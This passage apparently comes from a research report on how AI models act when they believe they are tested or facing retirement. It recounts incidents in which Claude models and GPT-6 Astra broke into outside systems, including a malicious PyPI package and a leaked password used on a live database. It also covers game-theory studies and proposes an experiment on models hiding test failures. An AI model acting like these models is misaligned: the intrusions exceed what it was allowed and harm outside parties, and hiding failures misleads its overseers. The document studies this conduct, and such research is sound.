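Believing that it is being tested can also make a model more reckless. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. Each model had to find a hidden piece of text on a practice target. It was told that it had no internet access, but an error in the test setup gave it access.

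Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public site from which programmers install code. Fifteen outside machines installed it, probably all belonging to security firms that check new packages. One of these machines leaked a password, which the model used to enter a company's live database. The model wrote throughout that it was in a simulation. Other copies of the model, shown each piece of evidence separately, judged that 79% of it pointed to a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said so for about 1% of its actions.

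Anthropic reran parts of the incident with altered evidence to see whether the belief had caused the conduct. When Anthropic added clearer signs of a real network just before the model committed to the plan, the share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it went ahead in roughly 45% of runs however clear the signs were. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of runs.

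So Mythos 5's talk of a simulation may have been partly an excuse. It also admitted possible harm 27% of the time when the researchers described its answer as a private note, compared with 13% otherwise. Anthropic found weak signs in the model's internal activity that it was less sure about the simulation than it claimed.

There is stronger evidence that belief affected conduct in another of the incidents, which involved an unreleased research model. The model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real, wrongly decided that it was a replica, and attacked strangers' systems. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company. When Anthropic reran this moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of cases. It always stopped if the researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, and never stopped if the statement said the situation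 was simulated.

Thinking about a test made these models behave worse, whereas Opus 4 blackmailed less when it thought it was in one. This may be because the tests seemed to measure different things. A model that suspects the blackmail scenario is a test will probably guess that the testers want to see whether it behaves well. In the hacking exercise, success meant finding the hidden text, so a model trying to please its judge had a reason to keep attacking. This would fit the o3 results. But the research model may have thought that nobody could get hurt in a simulation, and a judge who condemns harm would have nothing to punish there. Researchers could separate these explanations by telling some models that testers will mark down any attack outside the exercise, even on a simulated target.

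Clear rules seem to reduce misbehavior. For OpenAI's system card, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave GPT-6 Astra simulated security exercises in which internet access seemed to be open by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, but in only 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, and UK AISI could not tell how much this affected its behavior.

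Newer Claude models are more careful, but not reliably. In a simulated copy of the PyPI case, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The two newer models attacked only after writing, correctly, that their environment was simulated.

### Language models in the last round

Games with a known last round test the final-period problem more directly. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models play the prisoner's dilemma and other games against one another and against programs with fixed strategies. The prisoner's dilemma used the payoffs given earlier in this report, and the prompt specified ten rounds. The table shows how often three of the models cooperated across the ten-round games.

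| Model | Round 1 | Before the last round | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99–100% | Declining gradually | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | Above 54% through round 9 | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | Below 3% | Below 3% | Below 3% |

Gemini 3 Pro behaved almost exactly as the final-period problem predicts, except that its cheating did not spread back to the earlier rounds. According to Affonso, people usually cooperate in 10% to 20% of final rounds, so Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated much more at the end than people do.

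Affonso suggests that Claude may treat cooperation as valuable in itself, and notes that it still wrote about fairness in the last round. But he accepts that Claude may not have applied backward induction. The figures include games in which the other player had already cheated, so some of Claude's decline could be retaliation. Retaliation is a less likely explanation for Gemini's decline, because its cooperation fell from above 54% to zero in a single round. No money or later consequence depended on any of these choices, so a model had little to lose by being generous.

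When models don't know which round is last, they have little reason to change their behavior in it. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes a version of the game that always lasted 15 rounds, although the prompt never mentioned an end. The models could send each other messages. Average cooperation stayed between 89% and 95% through the last round. An earlier version of the paper compared this with the prediction that every player will cheat, but a corrected version points out that the prediction applies only when players know which round is last.

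Models can also misjudge how long a game will last. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), Payne and Alloui-Cros reproduce a Gemini model's reasons for cooperating in a game with a 75% chance of ending after each round. The model expected the game to last four rounds and decided that a good reputation would be worthwhile. Such a game lasts only 1.33 rounds on average, and four would be right if 75% were the chance of continuing. This error made the model more cooperative. With the true 25% chance of continuing and a partner who never forgives, steady cooperation earns 3/0.75 = 4 points on average, while cheating from the start earns 5 + 0.25/0.75 = 5.33.

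*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) uses prompts that give a continuation probability in some sessions and a fixed number of rounds in others. This design suits the question better than either kind of game alone. Adding a promise of later evaluation to half the sessions of each kind would make it close to the experiment on human believers proposed earlier.

### An experiment on retirement

None of these studies tests whether a model behaves better because it expects someone to evaluate its conduct after deprecation. A developer could run such a test shortly before retiring a model, without lying to the model.

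The developer would train four groups of copies on different sets of true documents. Two groups would learn the date when the developer will withdraw the model, and the other two would not. One group in each pair would also learn that independent reviewers will examine the model's records with better tools after the withdrawal. They would learn that if the reviewers find that the model deceived anyone, it will lose something it has asked for, such as a gift to a charity of its choice. The other group in each pair would read documents of the same length about how the developer stores old models, with no mention of an evaluation. The developer would have to carry out the evaluation it promised.

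All the copies would then do the same work and report on it. In some tasks, the researchers would plant a fault that makes a test fail, and a copy could make its work look better by leaving the failure out of its report. Since the researchers know where the faults are, they can count concealed failures without relying on what the copies say. This table gives invented results that would support the theory.

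| | No later evaluation promised | Later evaluation promised |
|---|---|---|
| Retirement not announced | 20% conceal the failure | 15% conceal the failure |
| Retirement announced | 35% conceal the failure | 18% conceal the failure |

Here the news of retirement raises concealment by 15 points among copies that expect no evaluation, but by only 3 points among those that expect one. As in the proposed experiment on human believers, the important figure is the 12-point gap between these two increases.

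Detecting a gap of that size with 80% probability would take about 360 independent runs in each group. A developer could do that quickly, though many runs of one copy on similar tasks would provide less evidence than the same number spread over several copies and many tasks. The larger advantage over research on people is that the developer would choose at random which copies expected a judgment.

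The o3 study suggests adding two more groups, which would be told that the later examiners care only about how much work the model finished. If these copies concealed more failures than copies given no promise, the model would be trying to please its future judges, and its honesty would depend on whether they valued honesty. The researchers should also use probes to check whether the copies suspected a test, because a copy that thinks the arrangement is fictional has no reason to fear the examiners.

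The announcement of retirement might make no difference in any group. That could mean that the model's honesty doesn't depend on its future, or that each copy already treats the end of its own conversation as its final period. To find out which, researchers could repeat the experiment with the end of the conversation in place of retirement, telling some copies that the current task is their last and others that more will follow.
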